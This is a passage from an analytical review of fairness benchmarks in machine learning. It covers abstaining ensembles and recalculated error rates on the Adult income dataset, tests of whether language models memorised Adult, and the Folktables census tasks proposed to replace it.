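The denominator counts the ordered pairs of different models, and 2·B0·B1 counts the pairs that disagree. Suppose 80 of 101 models predict a low income for someone and 21 predict a high one. There are 101 × 100 = 10,100 pairs, and 2 × 80 × 21 = 3,360 of them disagree, so self-consistency is 1 − 0.333 = 0.667. Self-consistency is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50, in which case a model picked at random is about equally likely to predict a low or a high income.

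The measure doesn't use the true label, so 101 models can agree perfectly and all be wrong. It shows only whether the prediction would have been the same with a different draw of the training data.

On Adult, random forests (models that combine many decision trees) were fairly stable. Most people had a self-consistency above 0.9, whereas about half of the people in COMPAS were below 0.7. But predictions in Adult were more arbitrary for men than for women, while COMPAS showed almost no difference by race. This is probably because few women in Adult come near the $50,000 threshold, so models can agree on a low income for most of them, while more men are borderline cases.

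### An ensemble that declines to predict

Cooper and colleagues used self-consistency to build a classifier that can abstain. In the simple version, 101 models vote on each person, and the classifier predicts the majority label only if self-consistency is at least 0.75. That requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree, so the person with the 80 to 21 split would get no prediction.

In the other version, called super ensembling, each of the 101 voters is itself a group of models (51 on Adult) that decides by majority. These voters are steadier, so they agree more often and the classifier abstains less.

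The people the method leaves unclassified are mostly hard cases. With random forests on Adult, the error rate was close to 40% among those the simple version left out and 8% among those it classified. Single forests had an error rate of 17%. However, the simple version left out 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women. Super ensembling left out only 5.4% of men and 2.0% of women, but its error rate was 14%.

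Cooper and colleagues report that once they accounted for this variation, most of the benchmarks they tested were close to fair without any fairness intervention. They conclude that many published disparities may come from testing only a few models, since individual models on these datasets can have very different error rates for each group. They tested COMPAS, two credit datasets, three recent census tasks for California, and large mortgage datasets that they released.

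Adult was one of two exceptions. With random forests, its gap in false negative rates between men and women fell from 6.3 points to 4.1 with simple ensembling and 5.8 with super ensembling. With logistic regression, the gap fell only from 6.7 points to 6.5 or 6.6. Logistic regression models on Adult already make the same prediction for nearly everyone, so there was little instability to remove.

In their text, Cooper and colleagues define the false negative rate in the usual way, as the share of high earners whom the model misses. In their results, though, the false positive and false negative rates add up to the group's total error, so both are shares of everyone in the group. A group with few high earners will then have a low "false negative rate" even if the model misses most of them, and the gaps between groups partly reflect how many high earners each group has.

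The published figures are detailed enough to recalculate the usual false negative rate. High earners make up 11.4% of all women, and the high earners missed by single random forests make up 5.3%, so the model misses 46% of high-earning women.

| Random forests on Adult | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed, as a share of the whole group** | | | |
| Single forests | 5.3% | 11.6% | 6.3 points |
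| Simple ensemble | 3.5% | 7.6% | 4.1 points |
| Super ensemble | 4.9% | 10.7% | 5.8 points |
| **Missed, as a share of high earners** | | | |
| Single forests | 46% | 37% | 10 points |
| Simple ensemble | 46% | 29% | 17 points |
| Super ensemble | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

By the usual definition, the models miss high-earning women more often than high-earning men, the reverse of what the published gap suggests. The simple ensemble also makes equal opportunity worse. It misses fewer high-earning men because it declines to classify the difficult cases, but it still misses nearly half of the high-earning women it does classify.

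The same recalculation affects the broader finding. For logistic regression on COMPAS, Cooper and colleagues report false positive rate gaps of 1.8 to 3 points. When the rates are calculated only among people who did not reoffend, the gap is 7 to 9 points, with higher rates for non-white defendants. Whether COMPAS is "close to fair" therefore depends partly on the denominator. The self-consistency results are unaffected because they don't use the labels, and they remain a good reason to distrust conclusions based on one or two trained models.

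### Which problems would follow researchers to new data

The disparity between men and women seems specific to Adult. It persists when hundreds of models' predictions are combined by vote, so an unlucky training sample can't explain it. It also isn't typical of income prediction in general. Logistic regression misses 48% of high-earning women and 38% of high-earning men on Adult. On the recent California income task, the figures imply that it misses 26% of high-earning women and 30% of the men.

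Other faults, such as the discarded respondents and the lost dollar incomes, date from the file's creation, so careful preparation can't undo them. Fabris and colleagues note that the Census Bureau had also filled in some missing answers.

The confusion over row counts also comes partly from Adult itself. Because it has two files, blank entries and redundant columns, everyone who uses it has to make several small decisions. A cleaner release would make many of these decisions unnecessary.

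Researchers using Adult often merge small groups, leave choices undocumented and test only a few models, and they have already brought some of these habits to ACSIncome, the task designed to replace it. *Where to Intervene?* uses only Utah, with 16,337 people and an income threshold of $38,000. Naidu combines California, Texas and New York, keeps the $50,000 threshold and uses only 50,000 of the roughly 843,000 people. Cooper and colleagues use only California and reduce race to two groups, while Kher and colleagues keep five. Results from these papers are no easier to compare than results on Adult.

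Data preparation choices that make no difference in one dataset may still matter in another. *Smallset Timelines* applied four sets of preparation choices to census data from three states. The demographic parity results differed significantly among the four sets in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah.

A larger dataset doesn't guarantee stable predictions. The California income task has more than six times as many rows as the version of Adult that Cooper and colleagues used, but their simple ensemble, with single decision trees as its members, abstained on about half of the people in California, compared with 18% of women and 38% of men in Adult. This may be partly because $50,000 is much closer to the middle of recent incomes, so more people are near the threshold. With logistic regression, the ensemble abstained on only about 1% of people in California, so stability depends heavily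 on the type of model as well as on the data.

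## Language models that have already seen the dataset

Language models such as GPT-4 are a newer kind of classifier. They learn to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the web, where Adult has been available since 1996. If that collection includes Adult, a researcher who tests a model on Adult may be testing it on people whose incomes were in its training data. This overlap between training and test data is called contamination. It became a concern for tabular data only after Ding and colleagues published their critique in 2021.

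### Testing a model's memory of a file

OpenAI has not published the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) looked for signs of contamination in the models' answers. A public table usually circulates as one text file, with its rows in a fixed order. A model could not work out the exact survey weight of the fourth person in Adult's file from general knowledge of American workers, so a model that repeatedly gets such values right must have been trained on them.

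They used four tests:

1. The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file and asks it to continue.
2. The row completion test gives it consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asks for the next one.
3. The feature completion test gives it one person's row with a single, nearly unique value missing, and asks for that value. On Adult this was fnlwgt, the survey weight, which has about 21,600 different values among the 32,561 people in the training file.
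4. The first token test asks only for the start of the next row and compares the model's success rate with that of a simple guess, such as the most common value.

Passing any of these tests is strong evidence of memorization. Failing is weaker evidence against it, because a model may have memorized text that these prompts don't elicit.

On Adult, both models passed only the header test. *CoRTeC* (2026), a paper on generating artificial tables that protect privacy, repeated the tests in November 2026 on Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer model, and got almost the same result.

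| Test on Adult | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the start of the file | Yes | Yes | Yes (rows 2 to 25) |
| Random rows completed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 25 |
| Survey weights completed | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 25 |
| First tokens completed | 24% | 27% | 32% |
| First tokens by simple guessing | 26% | 26% | 28% |

The models probably memorized the opening rows because so many tutorials print them. Those rows are less than 0.1% of the training file, and none are in the donors' test file. GPT-4 seems to have memorized little of the rest of Adult. It completed none of the 250 rows it was tested on, which suggests that it could complete at most about 1% of the dataset's rows. By comparison, it completed 222 of 250 random rows from the Titanic passenger list. The Gemini result is weaker evidence, since 25 failures rule out only rates above about 11%.

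A model that cannot recite a dataset's rows may still have learned from them. Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) distinguish memorizing a dataset from learning its statistics in a companion paper also called *Elephants Never Forget*. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could list Adult's columns and their permitted values, and when prompted for sample rows, they generated fictional people whose attributes were correlated much as in the real data.

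### Accuracy on disguised data

To test whether familiarity improves predictions, Bordt and colleagues gave the models 20 labeled examples and asked them to predict other people's incomes. They wrote each row as a list, such as `IF Age = 30, WorkClass = Private, [...] THEN Income =`, and repeated the experiment with versions of the data that were progressively harder to recognize.

The "perturbed" version changes digits so that values shift by about 1%. The "task" version also rounds the numbers, rewords the column names and categories ("United-States" becomes "USA"), and removes the dataset's name from the instructions. The "statistical" version replaces names with codes such as X1 and rescales all the numbers, so that only the numerical patterns remain.

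The comparison required data that the models could not have seen, so the study used five newer or less accessible datasets, including a version of ACSIncome built from 2022 survey answers. Neither GPT model could name that version's columns or continue its file.

| Version | GPT-3.5, Adult | GPT-4, Adult | Llama 3.1 70B, Adult | Gemma 2 27B, Adult | GPT-4, ACSIncome 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
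| Original | 78% | 81% | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| Perturbed | 78% | 81% | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| Task | 75% | 79% | 72% | 78% | 77% |
| Statistical | 70% | 63% | 72% | 73% | 57% |

Bordt and colleagues report that disguising the data lowered accuracy by an average of 6 percentage points on the datasets the models had memorized, but on Adult the two GPT models lost only 2 or 3 points between the original and task versions. Much of the average drop comes from Titanic, where GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 80%.

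On Adult, changing the digits had almost no effect, which fits the models' failure to recall random rows. Accuracy fell only when the familiar wording disappeared, so the models seem to have benefited from recognizing the dataset rather than individual people. The drop was 5 points for Llama and 4 for Gemma, compared with 1 point for GPT-4 on the new survey data. Each figure has a standard error of about 1 point.

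Even with the original wording, the language models did not do very well. Logistic regression was 86% accurate on Adult in the same experiment, and a program that always predicts a low income is right about 76% of the time. In the statistical version, all four language models were less accurate than that program.

### Multiple-choice tests on newer models

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, argue that reciting rows is too strict a test. They ran Bordt and colleagues' tests on six openly available models, most of them fairly small, and none passed any of the tests on Adult, not even the header test. They then tried multiple-choice questions. In one kind, the model is given a row with three values missing and has to pick the right combination from five options, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

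The models tested this way scored between 44% and 72% on Adult, with the largest scoring highest. When the researchers replaced all the names with codes, scores fell to between 12% and 25%. They concluded that all six models in their final comparison were contaminated with Adult.

This conclusion seems too strong, because common sense can answer many of the questions. One example describes a high earner with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week. The correct option is a 39-year-old in a professional occupation, and the alternatives are farm and clerical workers, two of them over 80. Someone who had never heard of Adult would probably get it right. Replacing the names with codes prevents a model from using either common sense or any memory of the dataset, so the fall in scores can't show which one it had relied on. On Adult, no model did significantly better than a baseline that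 used only how common each value is in its column.

*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses a different test. It gives the model every row except those with one label, then checks whether the model can still assign that label correctly. A classifier that learns only from the rows it is given would score zero, but the language model labeled the hidden irises in the Iris dataset almost perfectly. The test would be less useful on Adult, because Adult has only two labels and anyone who sees "<=50K" can guess the other.

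When a training collection is public, researchers can search it for test data. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) did this for Tabula-8B, a language model built for tables. The paper found all 753 rows of a test dataset on women's employment in the model's training data, including the labels, so the model's 99.6% accuracy on that dataset is not evidence that it can predict cases it hasn't seen. Some column names differed between the copies, so a simple search for identical rows could have missed the overlap.

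### Using Adult to test language models for fairness

Despite these concerns, researchers use Adult to test whether language models treat groups differently. They turn each row into text, ask the model whether the person earns more than $50,000, and compute the usual disparities from the answers. The prompts vary considerably. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) replaces the column codes with plain descriptions and removes sex and race. *Prompt Fairness* (2025) describes each person in a narrative and instructs the model to treat gender and race as inaccessible. With either approach, the text still reveals a person's sex if it calls her a wife.

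An early study, *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (2023), asked GPT-3.5 to predict incomes without giving it any labeled examples. Its true positive rates for men and women differed by 48 percentage points, a far larger gap than that of a random forest or neural network trained on Adult. On German Credit the same model showed almost no disparity, but only because it rated nearly everyone a good risk.

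*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* reports a larger comparison with newer models. The table shows its results for men and women without any fairness intervention. The language models received no labeled examples, except in the last row.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four conventional classifiers (average) | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
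| GPT-4o-mini | 76.8% | 26.2 points | 17.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.7% | 29.0 points | 14.2 points |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 82.4% | 25.0 points | 28.9 points |
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 26.2 points | 31.6 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 75.0% | 44.5 points | 49.2 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained further on Adult | 87.1% | 16.8 points | 5.5 points |

Without further training on Adult, all five language models were less accurate than the conventional classifiers and had larger gaps on both measures. GPT-5 was the most accurate of the five but had the second-largest equal opportunity gap. Further training on Adult's full training set removed GPT-4o-mini's disadvantage, but its accuracy of 87.1% is only about what gradient-boosted trees achieve.

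Earlier studies had reported better fairness results for language models, and *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* attributes much of the difference to their test sets, which had equal numbers of men and women and of high and low earners. The paper compared such a balanced sample of 512 people with a random one, using eight fairness interventions and a plain prompt. Averaged over all nine, the demographic parity gap between men and women was 7.4 points on the balanced sample and 16.2 on the random one. The equal opportunity gap barely changed, from 9.3 points to 8.9.

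Balancing the sample gives men and women the same base rate, which narrows the demographic parity gap but shouldn't affect a measure computed only on high earners.

For race, the equal opportunity gap rose from 9.0 to 17.2 points, but this could easily be noise, because a random sample of 512 people from Adult includes only about 11 non-white high earners.

### What contamination could do to the results

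Contamination would affect the two fairness measures differently. Suppose a model remembers the labels of a share m of the test set, equally in every group, and treats everyone else as it would treat new people. It finds all the high earners it remembers, so

measured equal opportunity gap = (1 − m) × gap on new people

If the gap on new people is 15 points and the model has memorized 40% of the labels, the measured gap is only 9 points. A model that had memorized every label would appear to satisfy equal opportunity perfectly, however large its gap on people outside the dataset.

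Its demographic parity gap, however, would equal the difference in base rates between men and women, which is about 19 points in Adult. All five language models in the table had larger gaps before further training, so remembering more labels would have made them look fairer on this measure too.

There is little sign that this has happened on a large scale with Adult. The models tested so far can't complete random rows, and they are no more accurate than conventional classifiers. On Titanic, by contrast, GPT-4 was 96% accurate, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

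*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* acknowledges that its language models may have seen the data, but argues that this would more likely have helped than hurt them. This is a good argument about accuracy, since conventional classifiers won even though the language models may have had an unfair advantage. If a language model had won, the result would have been much harder to interpret.

Silvestri and colleagues argue that contamination matters even if it doesn't raise the score, because researchers can no longer assume that the test data is new to the model. They also warn that larger models may make better use of what they have seen, which would exaggerate the benefits of model size. But they did not measure how much contamination raises scores, and their multiple-choice results on Adult don't establish that it raises them.

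Prior exposure to the dataset also complicates studies of stereotypes. If a language model predicts low incomes for women in Adult, it may be applying a general assumption about women's pay, or it may have learned the patterns of this particular dataset, including its oddly small number of wives. Testing the model on Adult alone can't distinguish these explanations, and naming the dataset in the instructions makes them even harder to separate.

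None of this affects a classifier trained from scratch on Adult, such as logistic regression or a decision tree. It starts with no information about the people in the test file, so the older results on fairness interventions are no less reliable than before. The exception is a method that uses a language model at some stage, for example to generate artificial training data. *CoRTeC* does this, so its tests included a search for copied rows, which found no artificial row that matched a real one in Adult's training file.

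### Newer datasets will have the same problem

Replacing Adult with another public dataset solves the problem only for a while. *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning* (2024) tests language models on both Adult and census tasks from 2018, but the 2018 data was already public when companies trained those models. *Do You Really Need Public Data?* (2025) found no sign that GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had memorized individual records from the American Community Survey. All three could still identify the survey from its column names and first few rows.

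The Census Bureau releases new survey data every year, so researchers can choose a year that a model has not seen, as Bordt and colleagues did with the 2022 data. They have to choose again for each new generation of models, and older results will not be directly comparable with newer ones. Each new year of data covers new people but mostly the same questions, so it protects against memorized labels better than against familiarity with the survey.

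Restricting access may also help. Bordt and colleagues found no evidence that the GPT models had memorized rows from a credit dataset that requires registration, although both models could reproduce its column names. But requiring registration would remove one of the conveniences that made Adult popular.

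## The census tasks proposed as a replacement

Ding and colleagues built their replacement for Adult from the American Community Survey (ACS), another US Census Bureau survey. They released it in 2021 as Folktables, a Python package that downloads the Bureau's public files and turns them into prediction tasks.

### A larger survey that people must answer

Adult was drawn from a survey that interviews about 60,000 households a month. The ACS goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year and asks about topics including education, work, income, disability, citizenship and housing. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *American Community Survey Information Guide*, each address has about a 1 in 480 chance of selection in a given month, or 1 in 40 over a year. The Bureau first invites households to answer online, then sends a paper questionnaire to those that don't respond.

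People can decline to take part in Adult's survey, but federal law requires them to answer the ACS. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Top Questions About the Survey* explains that answering is mandatory because the ACS is legally part of the ten-yearly census, having replaced a long questionnaire that the Bureau used to send to some households. Punishment seems unlikely, since PolitiFact's *Americans must answer U.S. Census Bureau survey by law* reported in 2014 that the Bureau had not prosecuted anyone since 1970.

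The legal duty to respond still matters. When the Bureau tested a voluntary version of the survey in 2003, the response rate fell by 20.7 percentage points, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Community Survey* (2013). People who ignore a voluntary survey may differ from those who answer it, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that.

Folktables uses the Public Use Microdata Sample (ACS PUMS), the individual records the Bureau publishes from the survey. The Bureau says the sample covers about one percent of the US population. To protect privacy, the Bureau caps extreme values and gives locations only as areas of 100,000 people or more. It also fills in some missing answers, as it did in the survey behind Adult. Unlike that survey, the ACS includes people in prisons and nursing homes, though few of them would pass the filters for a task about workers.

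### The five tasks

Each task consists of a label, a filter that determines who is included, and a list of input columns. All five have columns for age, race and sex. The table shows the 2018 nationwide versions, with the accuracies Ding and colleagues report for always guessing the more common label, for logistic regression and for gradient-boosted trees.

| Task | Positive label | People included | Rows | Constant guess | Logistic regression | Boosted trees |
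|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income above $50,000 | Over 16, working at least 1 hour a week, income above $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 75.6% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago | Aged 19 to 34 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Civilian with a job, at work | Aged 17 to 89 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 74.3% | 78.5% |
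| ACSTravelTime | Commute over 20 minutes | Over 16 and employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 57.4% | 65.0% |

Some of the filters make a task harder or more focused. More than 90% of Americans live at the same address as a year earlier, so the mobility task keeps only young adults, who move more often. The health insurance task leaves out people aged 65 and over because they qualify for Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

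As on Adult, the constant guess satisfies all three fairness criteria, so meeting them never requires losing more accuracy than the trees gain over that guess. This gain is about 10 points on Adult, 16.6 on ACSIncome and 21.8 on ACSEmployment, so good and bad interventions can differ more on the latter two tasks than on Adult. On ACSMobility the gain is only 2.1 points, so an intervention that reaches parity there with almost no loss of accuracy has achieved very little.

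### How ACSIncome differs from Adult

ACSIncome's ten inputs are Adult's 14 attributes without the survey weight, the duplicate education column and the two columns for capital gains and losses. Several of the remaining columns are more detailed. Fairlearn's *ACSIncome* page counts over 500 occupations and over 200 places of birth, compared with 14 and 41 in Adult. The race column has nine codes instead of five. Husbands and wives share one code in the relationship column, so that column doesn't reveal a married person's sex.

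The most important difference may be the label. ACSIncome uses each person's total income instead of adjusted gross income, so a gap between men and women can't come from the way tax returns assign a couple's joint income.

Like Adult, all five tasks omit Hispanic origin, although the ACS data include it and a user can add the column.

### Errors and oddities in the other tasks

The employment label is negative for some people who have jobs. It is positive only for the survey code "Civilian employed, at work". People who were away from their jobs and members of the armed forces have separate codes and get a negative label, so the task treats a woman on maternity leave or a soldier as not employed. One of the inputs records active military service, which a classifier can learn to associate with having no job.

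The published size of the employment task doesn't fit its age filter either. The United States had about 327 million people in 2018, so a one percent sample would have about 3.3 million rows. The reported 3,236,107 rows must therefore include nearly everyone in the file, children included. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), which evaluates fairness methods on all five tasks, gives 2.3 million rows for the employment task. If the accuracies in the table also come from unfiltered data, the 78.5% is inflated, because age alone shows that a small child has no job.

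In the travel task, people who work at home are grouped with short commuters because they have no commuting time. A classifier can identify them perfectly, since "Worked at home" is one of the values in the means-of-transport column. This hardly mattered in 2018 but would matter much more in survey years after the pandemic.

### Defining a new task

The package also lets users write their own tasks, using a template called `BasicProblem`. *Auditing Bias*, a university course page, shows students how to fill it in. A user specifies:

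1. the columns to use as inputs
2. the column to predict
3. a rule that turns that column into a yes or no
4. the column that defines the groups
5. a filter for the rows
6. a rule for missing values, which the standard tasks mostly replace with −1

A user can lower the income cut-off to $25,000, for example, by copying ACSIncome and changing the third item from `x > 50000` to `x > 25000`. The students on the course predict employment without giving the model a person's race, but they name race as the group column so they can check the predictions for bias. The package's maintainers also have a version for testing language models. Their guide to it, socialfoundations' *Run folktexts benchmark with a custom ACS task*, uses the example of predicting whether someone has ever served in the military.

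This flexibility makes it easier to fix a bad task, but also easier for two papers to use different tasks under the same name. *Smallset Timelines* compared four versions of the income task and found that the equal opportunity gap between men and women in Utah differed significantly between the default $50,000 version and the other three. Those three made modest changes to the default, using a lower cut-off or a filter that also kept people who hadn't worked.

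### 255 datasets per task, and which years they cover

Folktables can build each task separately for 50 states and Puerto Rico and for each survey year from 2014 to 2018, which gives 51 × 5 = 255 datasets per task. The count leaves out the District of Columbia, which Adult's survey covered. Researchers can train a model on one dataset and test it on another to study distribution shift, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. *ShapShift* (2026), which tries to explain why a model's predictions change between populations, counts 32,385 possible pairs of datasets per task and samples 50 of them.

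The official range of years hasn't grown since 2021. *ShapShift* still used 2014 to 2018 in April 2026, and DataResponsibly's *ACSIncomeDataset* page, from another fairness library, lists the same five years. According to piwheels' *folktables* page, the package's only update since its first listed release came in February 2023. PyPI, the main index of Python packages, still offered that version in February 2026. The Census Bureau has kept publishing ACS data, and IPUMS USA now distributes the data for 2024.

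Using a later year takes some repair work because the survey's columns have changed:

- From 2019 a new relationship column replaces the one that Folktables expects, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *acs_relshipp_to_relp* page explains. Four of the five tasks use the old column as an input.
- The column for means of transport to work changed in the same year, which affects the travel task. The U.S. Census Bureau's *ACS2019 PUMS README* has notes on both changes.
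- The area codes in the 2023 file follow boundaries from the 2020 census, while those in the 2021 file follow the 2010 census, according to *Estimating Residential Displacement in the Central Puget Sound Region* (2026). The travel task uses these codes as inputs, so a model trained on 2018 data could mistake one place for another.

Researchers can use newer data, as Bordt and colleagues did when they built a 2022 version of ACSIncome for their memorization study. But most users use the defaults. Fairlearn offers only the 2018 data, and the documentation for socialfoundations' *folktexts.acs* package gives 2018 as the default year, so researchers looking for a recent replacement for Adult will usually get data that is eight years old.

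### Interventions work differently from state to state

Ding and colleagues ran a first set of experiments on the new tasks, mostly using ACSIncome and aiming for demographic parity by race. For each state, they trained boosted trees on 80% of the people, tested on the rest, and then applied three interventions: LFR, the reductions approach, and a separate decision threshold for each group.

The results differed widely by state. Adjusting the thresholds lowered accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 points in others. LFR reduced the disparity by about 10 points in some states and hardly at all in others. Conclusions drawn from testing either method in a single state could therefore depend on which state was chosen.

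Part of this variation may come from the fixed $50,000 cut-off, which is further above the median income in a poor state than in a rich one. *Smallset Timelines* found median incomes in 2015 of $45,000 in Connecticut, $36,000 in California and $31,100 in Utah, using the default filters. On IPUMS Adult, moving the cut-off changed how much accuracy was lost by enforcing parity for the same people, and keeping the cut-off fixed while moving between states has a similar effect. An experiment using each state's median as the cut-off would help separate the cut-off's effect from other differences between states, but Ding and colleagues don't report one.

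LFR's poor results in some states may also reflect its settings, which Ding and colleagues took from an Adult tutorial in the AIF360 toolkit and used for every state. Tuning LFR for each state might make its results more consistent.

Small samples are another difficulty. In a state with few Black residents, the test set may contain only a few dozen Black workers. If a classifier selects 30% of a group of 30 people, the 95% margin of error on that rate is 16 percentage points, which could hide or mimic a large disparity. Ding and colleagues warn that when a state has very few people with a particular characteristic, conclusions drawn from them "may be highly inaccurate".

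### Moving a model to another state

Ding and colleagues also trained models on data from one state and tested them on data from the other 49. Accuracy and disparity could each go up or down, and a model that satisfied demographic parity in the state it was trained on often failed to do so in other states.

The invented groups a and b, with base rates of 40% and 20%, show how this can happen. A lower threshold for group b brought both selection rates to 36%. Suppose the model moves to a state where group b's base rate is 35% and nothing else changes. Its true positive rate for group b is still 90% and its false positive rate 22.5%, so it now selects

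0.90 × 0.35 + 0.225 × 0.65 = 0.46

or 46% of group b, against 36% of group a. The correction has produced a 10-point gap in the other direction. Someone who adopts a fairness-adjusted model from elsewhere would have to measure the disparity again on local data, and would need to know people's groups to do it.

Adult can't produce this kind of result because it has no state column. The experiment is limited in scope, since it moves models without adjusting them. Resetting the thresholds with even a modest local sample might restore parity.

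### Disparities change less over time than accuracy

Ding and colleagues trained a model on national data from 2014 and tested it on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, while the demographic parity gap stayed almost constant. The same was true after each of the three interventions, so a model that satisfied parity in 2014 still satisfied it four years later. Ding and colleagues call this stability somewhat surprising and leave it unexplained.

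There is a fairly simple explanation for why the demographic parity gap stayed essentially constant. The measure depends only on whom the model selects, and a fixed model selects the same kinds of people every year, so the gap changes slowly as long as the two groups' ages, jobs and education do. Accuracy also depends on the true labels, which drift as wages rise and more people earn over $50,000. This explanation is incomplete, though, because the equal opportunity gap also depends on the labels and was essentially constant too.

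The tests over time and across places are less comparable than they seem. The test over time used national data, in which changes in different states can cancel out, and covered only four years, none with a recession. The test across places compared individual states. Tracking individual states over the same years would make the comparison fairer and show whether the stability holds in small samples.

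### Intervening nationally or state by state

A national lender or agency can train one model for the whole country or a separate one for each state. Ding and colleagues compared these options on ACSIncome. The gap in the table is the share of white people selected minus the share of Black people selected.

| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
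| No intervention | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Separate thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Every method was more accurate when applied state by state. This approach kept the national gap near zero with separate thresholds and reduced it further with LFR. The margins of error are about 0.1 points for accuracy and 0.2 to 0.3 points for the gaps, so chance is unlikely to explain these results.

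But the state models' advantage has little to do with applying the fairness intervention state by state. They are 1.1 points more accurate than the national model even without the intervention, and separate thresholds lower accuracy by about the same amount, 2.5 points nationally and 2.6 by state. State of residence isn't among ACSIncome's ten inputs, so the national model makes the same prediction for otherwise identical nurses in New York and Mississippi, while each state model covers only one state. Adding a state column to the national model might remove most of the difference.

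The choice still affects whether parity holds within each state or nationally. Separate models can select Black and white people at equal rates within each state, but if a larger share of one group lives in states with low selection rates, the national rates will differ. In this data, parity within states left a national gap of only 0.6 points. Other groups or tasks might force a choice between state and national parity, and Ding and colleagues say practitioners have little guidance on how to make it.

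The table also shows that LFR performed poorly on this task. Nationally, it lowered accuracy by 3 points and closed only about 1 point of a gap of nearly 18, whereas separate thresholds lowered accuracy less and closed almost all of the gap. This fits the researchers' conjecture that no other method will beat threshold adjustment on these datasets.

### Why more data did not close the gap

A common proposal for reducing unequal error rates is to collect more and newer data. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing boosted trees on IPUMS Adult and on ACSIncome, which has 32 times as many rows.

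| | IPUMS Adult, 1994 | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
| True positive rate, white people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The model identified a larger share of the high earners in both groups in 2018, but that share rose more for white people, so the gap was wider.

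More data does help in some fields. Ding and colleagues mention face recognition, where IBM retrained its system on a more diverse set of images and reported a tenfold drop in errors on darker-skinned women. A clear photograph contains the information needed to recognize the person, and a system trained on enough examples can learn to use it. With enough data, the error rate can approach zero for every group, so the gap between groups can also approach zero.

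Ten columns about a worker do not determine that worker's income. Suppose 100 people have identical values in all ten columns, and 40 of them earn more than $50,000. The most accurate single prediction for the group is that everyone earns $50,000 or less, which is wrong for those 40. With a million more rows, a model could estimate the proportion of high earners more precisely, but it still couldn't identify them. If Black high earners have profiles like this one more often than other high earners do, the model will misclassify a larger share of them, however large the dataset is.

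A mathematical result supports the same conclusion. A score is calibrated if it matches how often the label is positive, so that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 have a positive label. When base rates differ between groups, a calibrated score can't have equal error rates in each group unless it predicts perfectly. The difference in base rates comes from inequality in society, so a larger sample would only make the estimate of it more accurate, not remove it.

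The experiment is weaker than the theory because IPUMS Adult and ACSIncome differ in survey, label and columns as well as size, and 24 years of inflation had changed what $50,000 could buy. Training on 1%, 10% and 100% of ACSIncome would be a cleaner test of dataset size. The figures also do not establish that the gap grew, since the margin of error on the 1994 true positive rate for Black people is 7 to 8 points, more than twice the 3.3-point increase. They do show that a large, precisely measured gap remained in 2018.

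Ding and colleagues report accuracies of 79.7%, 81.7% and 80.8% for boosted trees on the 2018 income task in three different tables. The first used default settings and at most 100,000 people per state, while the second used tuned settings. The 2-point difference between these two is as large as many of the differences between methods that fairness papers report.

### The cut-off and the missing decision

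Ding and colleagues kept ACSIncome's cut-off at $50,000 so that the task could replace Adult. In the 2018 task, 36.9% of people had incomes above it, compared with 24% in Adult, mostly because consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018. The cut-off is as arbitrary as before, and it will move closer still to the median as incomes rise, so results from different survey years won't be strictly comparable.

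Fairlearn supplies the incomes in dollars and lets users choose the cut-off, but a choice that looks sensible can still be wrong. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) applies ACSIncome's filters but sets the cut-off at $56,000, which it describes as the median income. In the 2018 task, 63.1% of people have incomes at or below $50,000, so the median for this group is well below $56,000.

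The new tasks also share Adult's weakness of not corresponding to a decision about anyone. *TableShift* defends income prediction by pointing out that income determines eligibility for food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. But an agency deciding eligibility can check an applicant's actual income. The commuting task is no closer to a decision, since it's hard to think of anyone who would be harmed by a wrong prediction of whether a person's commute is longer than 20 minutes.

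Predicting public health coverage looks more promising, because an agency might want to find uninsured people and help them enroll, but the standard label doesn't identify them. It separates people with public coverage from everyone else, so someone with private insurance through an employer gets the same negative label as someone with no insurance. Researchers could define a better task from the survey's other columns, but the standard one has little practical use.

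Ding and colleagues present the tasks as a way to test methods, and tell users not to base conclusions about inequality on these datasets alone. They also warn that testing on data with few members of some groups can give the illusion of "checking a box" for fairness.

### Whom the rows represent

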